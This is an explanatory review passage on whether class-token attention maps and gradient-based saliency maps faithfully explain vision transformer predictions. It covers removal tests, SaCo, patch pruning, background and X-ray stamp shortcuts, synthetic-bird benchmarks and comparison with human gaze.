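A third way to alter a map is to change the photograph very slightly. Kurek, Trejter and colleagues (2025), in *[Re] Improving Interpretation Faithfulness for Vision Transformers*, repeated a 2024 study by Hu and colleagues on such adversarial changes, which are designed to mislead a network. Kurek and colleagues changed each colour value by at most 8 on a scale from 0 to 255, then compared the maps with the objects' outlines.

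They also tested Hu and colleagues' remedy, which adds random noise to the picture and removes it with an image-generating model before the ViT sees it. The table compares their average IoU for ViT-Base with Chefer and colleagues' scores for the same pictures without an attack:

| Map | No attack (Chefer and colleagues) | Attack | Attack, then noise and cleaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw attention | 46 | 43 | 46 |
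| Rollout | 55 | 52 | 58 |
| Grad-CAM | 41 | 42 | 47 |
| Chefer and colleagues' method | 62 | 52 | 58 |

Differences of up to 3 points may come from hardware or other details, so the attack hardly affected the first three maps on this measure. Only Chefer and colleagues' method clearly lost accuracy. This is not necessarily a fault, because the attack can change the predicted class, and a class-specific map should change with it. If the network now classifies a dog as a teapot, a map of the evidence for "teapot" need not outline the dog.

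For the same reason, the experiment doesn't show that maps change while predictions stay the same. It didn't hold the predictions fixed. An unchanged IoU also doesn't prove that a map stayed the same, since two different maps can overlap the object equally well.

The remedy improved most maps of ViT-Base, but it could increase the running time more than tenfold. In DeiT, it raised the score of Chefer and colleagues' method from 46 to 60 but lowered raw attention's score from 44 to 38.

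Kurek and colleagues also criticise what the original study calls a "faithful" ViT. Its definition requires that small changes to the image leave the prediction nearly the same, and that the most highlighted patches largely stay the same. If $T_k(x)$ is the set of the $k$ highest-ranked patches for picture $x$, the second condition for a slightly changed picture $x'$ is

$$\frac{|T_k(x)\cap T_k(x')|}{k} \geq \beta$$

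where $\beta$ is the required overlap. Kurek and colleagues would call such a network robust instead of faithful. They are right to separate the two, because a map that always highlights the centre of the picture meets this condition perfectly, whatever the classifier uses. They also found a counterexample to one of the study's mathematical claims and had to revise it.

A cleaner experiment would adapt Jain and Wallace's search to images. It would look for a small change to the photograph that changes the attention map as much as possible while keeping every class probability within a fixed tolerance. The network itself would compute the new attention weights, so nobody could object that it would never produce them.

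## Does the prediction depend on the patches the class token attends to?

To some extent it does. Deleting the patches that get the most class token attention usually harms the prediction more than deleting patches at random. But the attention map ranks the patches only roughly, and maps that use the gradients of the class score do clearly better. The result also depends on how the patches are deleted, because an image transformer reacts very differently to a blacked-out patch than to a missing one.

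### The removal test

The full version of the removal test has four steps:

1. Rank the patches from the brightest to the darkest on the map.
2. Delete them one by one from the top of the ranking and record the class score each time. If the map is faithful, the score falls quickly.
3. Start again with the whole picture and delete from the bottom. If the map is faithful, the score stays high for a long time.
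4. Plot both curves against the share of patches deleted, and subtract the area under the first curve from the area under the second.

Suppose a picture has four patches and the class scores come out like this:

| Patches deleted | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| From the top | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0 |
| From the bottom | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0 |

The areas are 0.26 and 0.69, so the map scores 0.43. A random ranking scores 0 on average, because deleting from its top is no different from deleting from its bottom. A map that ranks the patches backwards gets a negative score.

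Some studies run the third step in reverse, starting with an empty picture and inserting patches from the top of the ranking. This gives the same curve read from right to left. These studies report the deletion and insertion areas separately.

### Rollout against gradient-based maps

In *What Helps—and What Hurts*, Su and Luo (2026) ran the test on a ViT-B/16, setting all 196 patches to zero in turn. They compared attention rollout with Chefer and colleagues' relevance propagation and two other gradient-based maps, AG-CAM and their own BiCAM. BiCAM multiplies the class token's attention to a patch by the effect of that patch's value on the class score, then sums the results over the last 8 of the 12 layers. It keeps negative results, so a patch can count against a class.

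| Map | ImageNet, deleting from the bottom | ImageNet, deleting from the top | ImageNet, difference | VOC, two kinds of object | COCO, two kinds of object |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rollout | 0.47 | 0.21 | 0.27 | 0.15 | 0.18 |
| Relevance propagation | 0.51 | 0.17 | 0.34 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| AG-CAM | 0.53 | 0.16 | 0.37 | 0.43 | 0.41 |
| BiCAM | 0.55 | 0.17 | 0.38 | 0.46 | 0.44 |

The last two columns also give differences. Rollout is well above 0 on ImageNet, so the attention weights contain information about which patches matter. The gradient-based maps score higher, but not by a huge margin.

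Rollout does much worse than the other methods when the picture contains two kinds of object. It produces one map for both classes, so its brightest patches may lie on the wrong object. When the highest-ranked patches were removed first, the average score on VOC was still 0.71 with rollout's ranking, compared with 0.47 with BiCAM's. The small gaps between the gradient-based maps deserve less weight because Su and Luo were testing their own method.

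They also scored the maps against object outlines, and this gave a different ranking. On ImageNet, relevance propagation had the lowest IoU of the four, at 0.20, while rollout had 0.36. Relevance propagation marked only about a fifth of the object, though 91% of what it marked was on the object. Apparently those few patches mattered more to the prediction than the larger area rollout covered.

The same conflict appears within BiCAM when its settings change. One setting is the number of layers. Another is a temperature that evens out the attention weights before they enter the map. On VOC, the results were:

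| Layers used | Temperature | IoU | Removal test |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 12 | 2 | 0.28 | 0.475 |
| Last 8 | 2 | 0.37 | 0.463 |
| Last 4 | 2 | 0.21 | 0.457 |
| Last layer only | 2 | 0.15 | 0.350 |
| Last 8 | 3 | 0.21 | 0.490 |

Su and Luo chose the second row, which has the best outlines. Two other settings rank the patches more faithfully, and one of them has an IoU of only 0.21. The fourth row is the closest to a class token map because it uses only the last layer's attention, corrected for what each patch contributes to the class. It retains about three quarters of the score, so most of the ranking comes from the last layer, though the earlier layers add a fair amount.

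### Does the raw map beat a random ranking?

Su and Luo did not include the raw last-layer map. Wu, Kang and colleagues (2024), some of whom had also worked on TokenTM, included it in *On the Faithfulness of Vision Transformer Explanations*, using a different test called SaCo. They object that the usual test deletes patches cumulatively, so the bright patches are already gone when it reaches the dim ones, and the two can't be compared directly. SaCo therefore deletes one group of patches at a time from an otherwise complete image.

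It sorts the pixels by brightness on the map and divides them into ten groups of equal size. Then it paints over each group in turn with the picture's average colour and records how far the network's confidence drops. Each pair of groups is a small test. If the brighter group causes a drop at least as large as the dimmer group does, the pair counts in the map's favour, and otherwise against it. Pairs count for more when the map shows a bigger difference between them:

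$$F = \frac{\sum_{i<j} \sigma_{ij}\,(s_i - s_j)}{\sum_{i<j} (s_i - s_j)}$$

Here $s_i$ is the total map value of group $i$, with the brightest group first, and $\sigma_{ij}$ is 1 if the brighter group in the pair causes the larger drop and -1 if it doesn't. For example, take three groups with map values of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 that cause drops of 0.2, 0.3 and 0.05. The first two are in the wrong order, which subtracts 0.3. The other two pairs are in the right order and add 0.5 and 0.2, so $F$ is 0.4 out of a possible 1.

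On ImageNet, averaged over three ViTs, the scores were:

| Map | SaCo |
|---|---|
| Random ranking | about 0 |
| Raw attention, last layer | 0.18 |
| Rollout | 0.25 |
| Last layer with gradients | 0.38 |
| All layers with gradients | 0.46 |

The raw map is only slightly better than a random ranking. Its score of 0.18 means about 59% of the comparisons are correct, weighted by the differences on the map, compared with 50% by chance. For the best map in the table, the figure is about 73%. Adding gradients to the last layer helps much more than adding the other layers without gradients.

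With five groups instead of ten, the raw map scored 0.32, and with twenty it scored 0.14, so it presumably separates broad regions better than it orders the patches within them. In one photograph of a linnet, a small finch, the raw map's third to sixth brightest groups had almost no effect on the network. Wu and colleagues suspect that the map was emphasising irrelevant objects and background there. Bright background patches would lower the score especially, because a few very bright patches create large differences on the map.

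The raw map also beats chance in the ordinary removal test. In the DeiT results published with TokenTM, the two accuracy areas were 23 points apart for raw attention and 11 for rollout. The raw map therefore does better than rollout here but worse in SaCo, so neither has a consistent advantage.

*Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* tested seven kinds of map on a network that sorts breast MRI scans into no lesion, benign and malignant. A DINOv3 ViT processes each slice of the scan, and a second transformer combines the slices. For the raw map, the researchers multiplied the class token's attention within each slice by the second transformer's attention to that slice. Deleting the highest-ranked patches first gave an area of 0.407 for the raw map and 0.512 for a random ranking, where lower is better. Inserting them first gave 0.562 and 0.505, where higher is better. The uncertainty ranges overlap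 for insertion but not for deletion.

| Test | Raw last-layer map | Rollout | Best gradient-based map | Random ranking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SaCo, three ViTs on ImageNet | 0.18 | 0.25 | 0.46 | 0 |
| Removal, DeiT on ImageNet | 0.23 | 0.11 | 0.42 | 0 (expected) |
| Removal, breast MRI | 0.155 | 0.152 | 0.301 | -0.007 |

Only scores in the same row are comparable. In each row, the raw map gets roughly half of what the best gradient-based map gets.

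Part of that gap arises because gradient-based maps are computed for a specific class and the raw map is not, rather than from how well the maps trace information through the network. The breast MRI study tested this by averaging each gradient-based map over the three classes, which removes the information about the class. The difference between insertion and deletion then fell from 0.301 to 0.053 for Grad-CAM, and none of the averaged maps scored above the raw map's 0.155. The averaging is crude, as the study acknowledges, and the classifier was right only 57% of the time. Still, the result suggests that the raw map's main weakness on this task was that it isn't specific to a class.

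Two other comparisons give only limited evidence about the raw map. In *SkipPLUS*, Mehri, Fayyaz and colleagues (2024) tested the raw map on three ViTs but show its scores only in radar charts. Their written results concern ways of combining layers. Multiplying layers, as rollout does, sometimes failed completely. With one text-based method applied to a ViT-Base, the products shrank to almost nothing, and the nearly blank maps did worse than a random ranking. Adding the layers worked better, particularly when the sum left out the noisy first half.

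The other is *Does Explainability Transfer?* by Nishankar, Pathirana and colleagues (2026), a benchmark of 13 methods on 8 networks. It tests rollout on ViT-B/16, but doesn't measure the faithfulness of the raw map or a random ranking. One of its two faithfulness measures deletes random sets of 224 features and checks whether sets with a higher map value cause a larger change in the output. All methods scored between -0.07 and 0.09 on every network, and a statistical test found no significant difference between them ($p = 0.57$). If the features are pixels, each set covers less than half a percent of the picture, which may be too little to affect the output. The second measure deletes 448 features at a time, in the order the map ranks them. Rollout had the lowest score on ViT-B/16, at -0.12, but the best method reached only 0.09.

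Rollout was also the most stable method on that network when the picture changed slightly. But Nishankar and colleagues point out that its maps are nearly flat, so little in them could change.

### Concentrated heads give better rankings

All these scores depend on how the heads are combined, and averaging them may hide useful information. *Gradient-Skipping Relevance Propagation for Efficient Explainability of Vision Transformers* (Buratti, Marchetti and colleagues, 2026) sorted the heads by how unevenly they distribute their attention. Maps from the most concentrated quarter scored 0.26 higher in the removal test than maps from all heads, while maps from the least concentrated quarter scored 0.09 lower. The results varied a lot, with a standard deviation of about 0.2 in both cases.

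The method uses attention between patches and leaves out the class token, so the figures may not apply to class token maps. This would be easy to check, since concentration can be computed without labels. But high concentration isn't always a good sign, because a head in a supervised ViT that puts nearly all its attention on two patches of sky is also very concentrated.

### What should replace a deleted patch?

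Painting over a patch replaces its content with something else. The network may never have been trained on photographs with black squares in them, so the score can drop because of the squares themselves and not because they hide the dog. Wu and colleagues' linnet photograph shows how badly this can distort the test. After the cumulative test had removed the top 30%, the confidence had dropped by more than 0.9 whether the ranking came from the raw map, came from relevance propagation or was random.

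The breast MRI study measured the problem by deleting the same patches in four ways. "Black" and "white" were values far outside the range of any real scan. The third fill was the darkest value in the scan itself. The fourth method, attention masking, uses no fill. It excludes the deleted patches from the attention computation, so no information from them reaches the other tokens. The table shows the area when deleting from the top, where lower is better:

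| Ranking | Black | Darkest real value | White | Attention masking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.355 | 0.476 | 0.409 | 0.512 |
| HiResCAM | 0.358 | 0.388 | 0.383 | 0.417 |
| Gradient attention rollout | 0.346 | 0.327 | 0.342 | 0.336 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.347 | 0.323 | 0.332 | 0.336 |

With attention masking, all three maps do clearly better than chance. With black squares, the choice of ranking hardly matters, and HiResCAM even does slightly worse than chance. A classifier that knows nothing about the scan would average about 0.33 over three classes, so the black squares probably destroyed the prediction almost at once, wherever they were. The darkest real value also looks black but did much less damage, so the problem is more the unfamiliar value than the darkness.

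Changing the fill can also reverse the order of two methods. Buratti and colleagues ran the test on ViT-Base with three fills. Finer-CAM scored 0.37 with the average colour and 0.31 with random values, while ViT-CX scored 0.28 and 0.35. But Buratti and colleagues' own method, GradSkip, was the best in their comparison with every fill, and on DeiT, Finer-CAM and ViT-CX kept the same order. Changing the fill may therefore reverse a lead of a few hundredths, but probably not a large one.

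A convolutional network needs a complete picture, so researchers have to fill in any deleted region. But an image transformer accepts any number of tokens, so Mehri and colleagues leave the deleted patches out of the input and keep the original position vectors for the rest. This answers the objection about strange colours, and attention masking has much the same effect.

ViTs tolerate missing patches remarkably well, so the insertion test can mislead on its own. When Mehri and colleagues inserted patches in random order, the network soon predicted the right class, and the random ranking scored highly. The same ranking did badly on the deletion test, because the class score stayed high as random patches were removed. Anyone who reported only the insertion area would conclude that random maps are good explanations. This is a strong reason to run the test in both directions, as Su and Luo did.

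This tolerance seems to contradict the linnet example, where painting over a random 30% of the picture ruined the prediction. The networks and measures differ, and one photograph proves little. But much of the discrepancy may arise because painting over a patch adds wrong information, while dropping it only removes information.

Painting over a patch also leaves its token for the network to use, while dropping the patch removes the token. If painting over a bright patch of empty sky changes nothing but dropping it lowers the score, the score depended on having a token at that position, not on the sky. If dropping it changes nothing either, another patch may have taken over its role, as happened with the sinks in CLIP.

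### Redundant evidence

Deleting patches the network was using may not change the prediction, because a picture often contains more evidence than the network needs. This problem arises however the patches are deleted.

Suppose a classifier gives "cow" a score of 0.9 if it finds either a cow's head or a pasture:

| Left in the picture | Score for "cow" |
|---|---|
| Head and pasture | 0.9 |
| Head only | 0.9 |
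| Pasture only | 0.9 |
| Neither | 0.1 |

Deleting only the patches that show the head, or only those that show the pasture, doesn't change the prediction. Both regions therefore seem irrelevant, even though together they account for the entire prediction. SaCo has this weakness because it restores each group of patches before deleting the next.

The cumulative test shows that something important is missing once both the head and the pasture are deleted, but not which of them mattered more. The curve is the same whether a map ranks the head or the pasture first. If the class token attends only to the head, the test can't show whether the map is right about the pasture.

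One solution is to average the effect of deleting each part over all possible orders of deletion, which gives its Shapley value. In half of the orders, the head is deleted first and the score doesn't change, while in the other half the pasture is already gone and deleting the head lowers the score by 0.8. The average is 0.4 for both the head and the pasture, which is a fair description of this classifier. With 196 patches, there are far too many orders to try, so researchers approximate Shapley values. Su and Luo mention one such method for ViTs that requires training an additional model for 19 hours on each dataset.

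Even Shapley values measure how the network responds to incomplete pictures. In the complete picture, the class token may get all the information it uses from the head, and the pasture may matter only when the head is missing. A removal test can't distinguish a network that works this way from one that always combines the two.

### Keeping only the attended patches

The opposite test removes the patches that the class token barely attends to and checks whether the rest are enough for the prediction. Engineers care about this test because a network with fewer tokens runs faster.

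Liang, Ge and colleagues (2022), in *Not All Patches are What You Need*, prune a 12-layer DeiT at layers 4, 7 and 10. Each time, they keep the patches that receive the most attention from the class token, averaged over the heads. They argue that attention is a natural measure of importance because the class token's output is a sum weighted by attention. This argument overlooks the values being summed, but the measure can still work well enough in practice.

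They first pruned a network that had been trained on complete pictures. Then they trained new networks with the pruning in place, either discarding the ignored patches or merging them into one averaged token. The accuracies on ImageNet were:

| Kept at each step | Patches left at the end | Trained on all patches, pruned later | Trained with pruning | Trained with pruning and merging |
|---|---|---|---|---|
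| 100% | 196 | 79.8% | – | – |
| 90% | about 143 | 79.7% | 79.9% | 79.8% |
| 80% | about 100 | 79.2% | 79.7% | 79.8% |
| 70% | about 67 | 78.5% | 79.4% | 79.5% |
| 60% | about 42 | 76.8% | 79.1% | 78.9% |
| 50% | about 25 | 73.8% | 78.4% | 78.5% |

The third column is the one relevant to an existing classifier. Its accuracy drops by only 1.3 points when a third of the patches survive to the end, and by 6 points when an eighth survive. High accuracy here is partly due to the general tolerance for missing patches, so we would need a comparison with random pruning at the same layers before crediting the attention weights.

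The last two columns show that training with the pruning in place recovers most of the 6 points. Those networks can classify from a few attended patches, but they learned to do so during this training, so they are little evidence of what the original network relied on. Merging the ignored patches instead of discarding them changed the result by at most 0.2 points.

Pruning also doesn't begin until layer 4, and by then the surviving tokens may already contain features of the discarded patches. The results show that the later layers can work with only a few tokens, but not that the whole network can work with only a few patches of the image.

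Dallain and colleagues avoid this by deleting patches before the first layer. They test DINO's maps region by region, using a procedure modelled on saccades, the eye's rapid movements. Accuracy rose much faster with regions chosen from the last layer's map than with random regions, especially over the first few steps. The attended regions gave better results even though they overlapped more and so revealed less of the picture. The classifier recovered most of its original accuracy with less than half of the pixels, but needed nearly all of them to match it fully.

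This is good evidence that the map finds informative regions, but it doesn't show that DINO's own classifier depends on them. In a second experiment, Dallain and colleagues cut out the single region that DINO's map ranked highest, about 2% of the picture, and gave it to a ResNet-50, a convolutional network. The ResNet-50 classified these crops more accurately than random crops, crops from the centre, or crops chosen by two models that predict where people look. DINO's attention played no part in how the ResNet-50 learned to classify, yet the map still picked out useful regions for it. A dog's face is informative to almost any classifier, so a map that finds dogs' faces will do well in this test whichever classifier it is supposed to explain. Im and colleagues' work, which sends selected patches to a second classifier, has the same limitation.

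The saccade experiment also includes pictures for which the attended regions did not decide the full model's answer. Dallain and colleagues found that the classifier got more pictures right at least once while the regions were being revealed than it did when it saw the complete pictures. For some pictures, then, the attended regions were enough for the correct label, but the classifier gave a different label to the complete picture. Something in the rest of the picture must have changed the outcome, and a map of the attended regions would not have shown what it was.

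Some of these cases are probably luck, because ten attempts give more chances than one. Of the pictures that the model classified correctly in only some of the ten steps, it got most right in just a few steps and others in more than half. Dallain and colleagues suggest that less informative regions can dilute a few distinctive ones once the whole picture is visible, and that a second object may compete for the label. Under either explanation, the attended patches would be enough for the right answer but would not determine the full model's answer.

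## When the true cue is known, does the map show it?

Few studies have tested this with class token attention, and their results are mixed. On pictures of artificial birds, attention rollout ranks body parts by importance about as well as the best gradient-based maps. On chest X-rays, individual attention heads often attend to text stamped in the corner, but it isn't clear that the diagnosis depends on the text.

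### Why the object's outline can be the wrong answer

Scoring an explanation by its overlap with the object's outline assumes that the classifier used the object. Suppose a classifier labels a photograph "water bird" because of the water. A map that highlights only the water correctly shows the reason for the label but has an IoU of 0, while a map that covers exactly the bird has an IoU of 1.

Scoring a map against the object's outline is circular, because the outline is the right answer only if the classifier relied on the object, and the map was supposed to show whether it did. If a classifier relies on the object in nine pictures out of ten, outline scores may still rank maps sensibly on average. But they favour the wrong map for the tenth picture, which is the one an auditor most needs to understand.

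Scores based on boxes can mislead even about localization, because a large box is easy to hit. Nishankar and colleagues found that Grad-CAM and a related method had the highest box scores on most ViTs. When they used exact masks instead, they found that most of this advantage came from scores close to the maximum rather than from accurate maps.

### ViTs can recognise a class from its background

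The circularity would matter little if ViTs could only recognise the object itself. Ghiasi, Kazemi and colleagues (2022), in *What Do Vision Transformers Learn?*, tested this on ImageNet pictures with boxes around the labelled objects. They masked either everything outside the boxes or everything inside them, and checked whether the correct class was among the network's top five:

| Network | Full picture | Object only | Background only |
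|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/32 | 98.4% | 93.9% | 28.1% |
| ViT-B/16 | 99.2% | 95.6% | 31.6% |
| ViT-L/32 | 99.3% | 93.9% | 31.1% |
| ViT-L/16 | 99.6% | 96.2% | 33.7% |
| ResNet-50 | 98.0% | 89.7% | 18.7% |
| ResNet-152 | 98.9% | 90.7% | 19.7% |
| MobileNetV2 | 96.1% | 86.8% | 15.9% |
| DenseNet-121 | 96.6% | 89.6% | 17.5% |

The ViTs recognised the class from the background alone in about 30% of pictures, compared with 16 to 20% for the four convolutional networks and 0.5% for random guessing. But the ViTs also lost less accuracy when the background was missing, 3 to 5 points compared with 7 to 9. So they can use the background when it is all there is, but they seem to depend on it less than the convolutional networks do.

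Ghiasi and colleagues point out that a box is a poor outline of an object. A box around a wolf also contains some of the snow at its feet, so the "object only" pictures still show some background, and ViTs may be better at using it. The "background only" pictures are cleaner, because a box usually contains the whole object. But the masked rectangle still reveals the object's size and proportions, and the pictures came from ImageNet's training set, so the networks may have memorized some of the backgrounds.

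### Birds on the wrong background

Waterbirds consists of composite pictures of birds on water or land. The background matches the bird in most training pictures, and only 56 of the 4,795 show a water bird on land. A classifier that relies on the background will do well on average but badly on mismatched pictures.

Ghosal, Ming and Li (2022), in *Are Vision Transformers Robust to Spurious Correlations?*, fine-tuned several networks on this dataset. Two of them, ViT-B/16 and DeiT-B/16, have the same architecture, but ViT-B/16 had already been trained on 12.8 million pictures and DeiT-B/16 on 1.3 million. To measure reliance on the background directly, the researchers also pasted each bird onto both kinds of background and checked whether a correct label stayed the same.

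| Network | Average accuracy | Accuracy on the hardest combination of bird and background | Same label on both backgrounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/16 | 96.8% | 89.3% | 93.9% |
| DeiT-B/16 | 85.9% | 44.6% | 71.9% |

With two possible labels, 44.6% accuracy is worse than guessing, so DeiT probably labels these pictures by the background more often than by the bird. If maps show what a classifier used, DeiT's maps should often highlight the water or land, while ViT-B/16's should highlight the bird.

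Ghosal and colleagues show maps only for ViT-B/16, as examples without scores. They used attention rollout, mainly to mark which patches each of the 576 patches attends to most. Patches in all parts of the picture attended most to the same few places, such as the beak and claws, even for a water bird on land.

This fits ViT-B/16's high accuracy, but it is weak evidence that the maps show the cue. In deep networks, rollout tends to make the rows for different patches similar, so we expect the patches to agree whatever cue the classifier uses. Their agreement on the bird is more informative. Still, a network that attends to the bird but bases its label on the background might produce the same maps, and only maps from a network like DeiT could rule that out.

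In another experiment, Ghosal and colleagues restricted each patch of the fine-tuned ViT-B/16 to attending to nearby patches, while the class token could still attend to all of them. The tighter the restriction, the lower the accuracy on the hardest combination, and at the tightest setting the network failed completely on the smallest group. They see this as a sign that the network relies heavily on the background. This setup could provide a stricter test of the class token's maps. Since the weights and pictures stay the same, researchers could compare the maps before and after the restriction to see whether the bright patches move from the bird to the background when the predicted label switches from matching the bird to matching the background.

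### Artificial birds with removable parts

Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and Roth (2023), in *FunnyBirds*, measured what the classifier depends on instead of assuming it. They rendered 50 species of artificial birds, each with its own combination of beak, wings, feet, eyes and tail. To test the beak, for example, they render the same scene without it and record how much the class score falls. They randomly removed parts from half of the training pictures, so the network is familiar with birds that have parts missing.

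The drop in the class score gives the true importance of each part. For a heat map, the importance of a part is the total brightness on it. Hesse and colleagues compare the two rankings with a rank correlation $\rho$ and rescale it to

$$\text{score} = \tfrac{1}{2} + \tfrac{1}{2}\rho$$

so that 1 means the same order, 0.5 no relation and 0 the reverse order. Other tests check which parts the map marks as important, meaning that they hold more than a certain share of its total brightness. These tests keep only the marked parts, remove the marked parts, or count how many unimportant parts and background objects the map leaves unmarked.

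The results for ViT-B/16 add two kinds of map to this comparison. RISE hides random regions of the picture and records the class score. Integrated gradients adds up gradients along a path from a blank picture to the real one.

| Map | Ranking of parts | Label stays with only marked parts | Label changes without marked parts | Unimportant items left unmarked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rollout | 0.76 | 0.80 | 0.82 | 0.80 |
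| Chefer and colleagues' method | 0.74 | 0.92 | 0.89 | 0.90 |
| RISE | 0.79 | 0.71 | 0.70 | 0.83 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.65 | 0.86 | 0.85 | 0.90 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.70 | 0.67 | 0.68 | 0.91 |

Rollout does surprisingly well at ranking parts. Its score of 0.76 corresponds to a rank correlation of 0.52, which is better than integrated gradients and about the same as Chefer and colleagues' method. For integrated gradients, two training runs of the same ViT differed by 0.03, so a gap of 0.02 means little. Rollout is worse at separating important items from unimportant ones. It marks about a fifth of the unimportant items, twice as many as Chefer and colleagues' method does.

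Hesse and colleagues also give each method an overall score. Rollout scores 0.52, far below the 0.86 for Chefer and colleagues' method. Most of this gap comes from a test of whether maps for different classes highlight different parts. Rollout scores 0 on this test because it can't produce a map for a chosen class. Without the test, rollout averages 0.79 and Chefer and colleagues' method averages 0.82.

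The good ranking doesn't show that rollout would expose a background shortcut. Hesse and colleagues checked that the background contains no information about the species, and removing background objects hardly changed the ViT's class score. The true cue is therefore always on the bird, and the test only measures whether a map identifies the right part. They also didn't include the raw last-layer map, so the result isn't evidence for that map.

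In *Ground Truth Evaluation of Neural Network Explanations with CLEVR-XAI*, Arras, Osman and Samek (2020) used a network that answers questions about objects in computer-generated scenes, so the question determines which objects are relevant. To answer "What colour is the small sphere?", for instance, the network should use the small sphere. This still assumes that a network with the right answer used the right object, though the assumption is safer here than for a photograph of a cow in a pasture. Arras and colleagues compared ten kinds of map on a convolutional network, so their results are not direct evidence about class token attention.

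### Text stamped on chest X-rays

Hospitals often stamp X-rays with codes or patient details. If one hospital treats more severe cases, a classifier can learn to predict disease from that hospital's stamp, and it will then fail at a hospital with different stamps. Earlier studies found that X-ray classifiers learn hospital-specific features of this kind.

Muhumuza and Kalenzi (2026), in *Spurious Attention Heads in Vision Transformers*, looked for such text in the class token's raw attention. They examined all 144 heads of a ViT-B/16 on chest X-rays and found one with unusually concentrated attention, in layer 8. On the first X-ray they examined, it gave a single patch with text in the top left corner 34.6% of its attention, 68 times the even share. They then compared its average attention to the top left corner with its average attention to the centre, where the lungs are. They counted an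 X-ray as affected if the ratio was above 2:

| Network | X-rays | Affected |
|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/16 | 200 from a COVID-19 collection | 62% |
| ViT-B/16 | 200 from the NIH | 79% |
| DeiT-Base | 200 from the COVID-19 collection | 88% |
| ViT-Large/16 | 200 from the COVID-19 collection | 80% |

These percentages don't measure how often a map highlights the text, because the ratio doesn't account for where the text is. The ratio can also be very high when the corner gets moderate attention and the centre gets almost none. In the affected COVID-19 X-rays, the ratio averaged 57.5, but the average corner patch got only about three times the even share. The 34.6% comes from a single X-ray and is not typical.

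Replacing the text gives better evidence that it draws the head's attention. Muhumuza and Kalenzi filled the corner with texture that matched its surroundings, and the head's attention to the corner fell in 79% of the X-rays. In those X-rays, its attention to the lungs rose by a factor of 1.52, while in the others it stayed about the same.

When they filled the corner with plain grey instead, it attracted even more attention than before. They think the head responds to the contrast between the grey square and its surroundings. Another possibility is that the grey patches became high-norm tokens, as uniform patches tend to. Either way, a test that deletes the text by painting it grey could make the map look worse than it is.

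The next experiment removed the head from a ViT fine-tuned to distinguish five diagnoses. If the head carried the shortcut, the predicted diagnosis should have changed more often for affected X-rays:

| Heads removed | Diagnosis changed, affected X-rays | Diagnosis changed, other X-rays |
|---|---|---|
| The head in layer 8 | 4.9% | 5.2% |
| The same head and two others | 9.8% | 11.7% |

There was no such difference. Muhumuza and Kalenzi conclude that the network stores the information from the text in many components, so removing three heads isn't enough to remove it. They argue that a weak signal can't explain the result, because replacing the text clearly changed the head's attention.

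That argument doesn't work, because the replacement experiment measured attention, not diagnoses. It shows that the text affects where the head attends, but the classifier may not use what the head collects there. The two additional heads are also weak candidates, since Muhumuza and Kalenzi chose them for their concentrated attention. A direct test would replace the text and check whether the diagnosis changes. If it does, the head's map pointed to a real cue; otherwise, the map would have led an auditor to suspect a shortcut that the classifier doesn't use.

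Another reason for doubt is that the head already attended to the corner when the network had learned only from ordinary photographs and had no diagnosis to make. Fine-tuning all layers on X-rays raised the share of affected pictures only from 61.5% to 62.5%, a difference of two X-rays. The average ratio fell from 35.6 to 29.2, although Muhumuza and Kalenzi suggest that fine-tuning reinforces the shortcut. More likely, fine-tuning left most of the head's behaviour unchanged.

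Because the head is in layer 8, its attention to the corner doesn't appear in the usual last-layer map.

*Evaluating Visual Explanations of Attention Maps for Transformer-based Medical Imaging* (Chung, Won and colleagues, 2025) compared attention maps with other methods more directly, using ordinary medical images. Its four datasets covered bowel polyps, breast tumours, inflammation of the oesophagus, and bone fractures and implants. Attention maps generally did better than Grad-CAM but worse than methods designed for transformers. The methods rank in the same order in many removal tests, but this result doesn't show which map would reveal a stamp.

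### Comparing maps with human gaze

Some researchers compare maps with where people look. In *There is More to Attention*, Ayyar, Benois-Pineau and Zemmari (2025) used eye-tracking data from people identifying the architectural style of Mexican buildings in 284 photographs. They also used 1,000 pictures from the mouse-tracking dataset SALICON.

Ayyar and colleagues' method, RFEM, computes a separate rollout for each head and keeps only the weights well above that head's average. A second version, RFEM-Class, adds gradients for the chosen class. They also compare AttnLRP, a recent form of relevance propagation for transformers. They report several measures of agreement with people, including correlation with a map of human gaze and the AUC. The AUC measures how well the map's brightness separates the places people looked at from the rest, and 0.5 is chance. The deletion score comes from a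 removal test, and lower is better.

| Map | Buildings: correlation | Buildings: AUC | Buildings: deletion | SALICON: correlation | SALICON: AUC | SALICON: deletion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rollout | 0.41 | 0.70 | 0.35 | 0.55 | 0.57 | 0.32 |
| RFEM | 0.45 | 0.77 | 0.32 | 0.60 | 0.58 | 0.32 |
| RFEM-Class | 0.49 | 0.81 | 0.28 | 0.68 | 0.61 | 0.32 |
| Chefer and colleagues' method | 0.45 | 0.75 | 0.33 | 0.63 | 0.58 | 0.33 |
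| AttnLRP | 0.42 | 0.62 | 0.32 | 0.67 | 0.49 | 0.31 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.39 | 0.57 | 0.41 | 0.63 | 0.50 | 0.32 |

Rollout agrees with people moderately well on the buildings but has the lowest correlation on SALICON. A single gaze score can mean little: on SALICON, AttnLRP is close to the best map by correlation but no better than chance by AUC. Yet in a second removal test on the same pictures, run in both directions, AttnLRP scored 0.26, compared with 0.30 for RFEM-Class and less than 0.08 for every other map.

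Agreement with human gaze measures a map's plausibility, which is how reasonable it looks to people, but not its faithfulness, because the gaze recording contains no information about the network. If a radiologist looks at the lungs and the classifier relies on the stamp, a misleading map of the lungs gets a higher gaze score than a faithful map of the stamp. Outline scores are circular in the same way, with the object in place of human gaze. In Knights's experiment, a network even learned to produce more human-like maps while its final class token stayed almost the same.

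Ayyar and colleagues report the two properties separately and consider both important, which is reasonable because a map that nobody can interpret has little practical value. By contrast, in *Bridging Human and Model Attention*, Stefani, Parpaiola and colleagues (2026) treat gaze as the ground truth for maps of birds, chest X-rays and faces. They use relevance propagation for their ViTs and other methods for other architectures, so a difference in gaze scores between two architectures may come from the methods. Even with one method throughout, a low score could mean that the network uses different evidence from people or that the map misrepresents the network's evidence, and we can't tell which from the gaze data.
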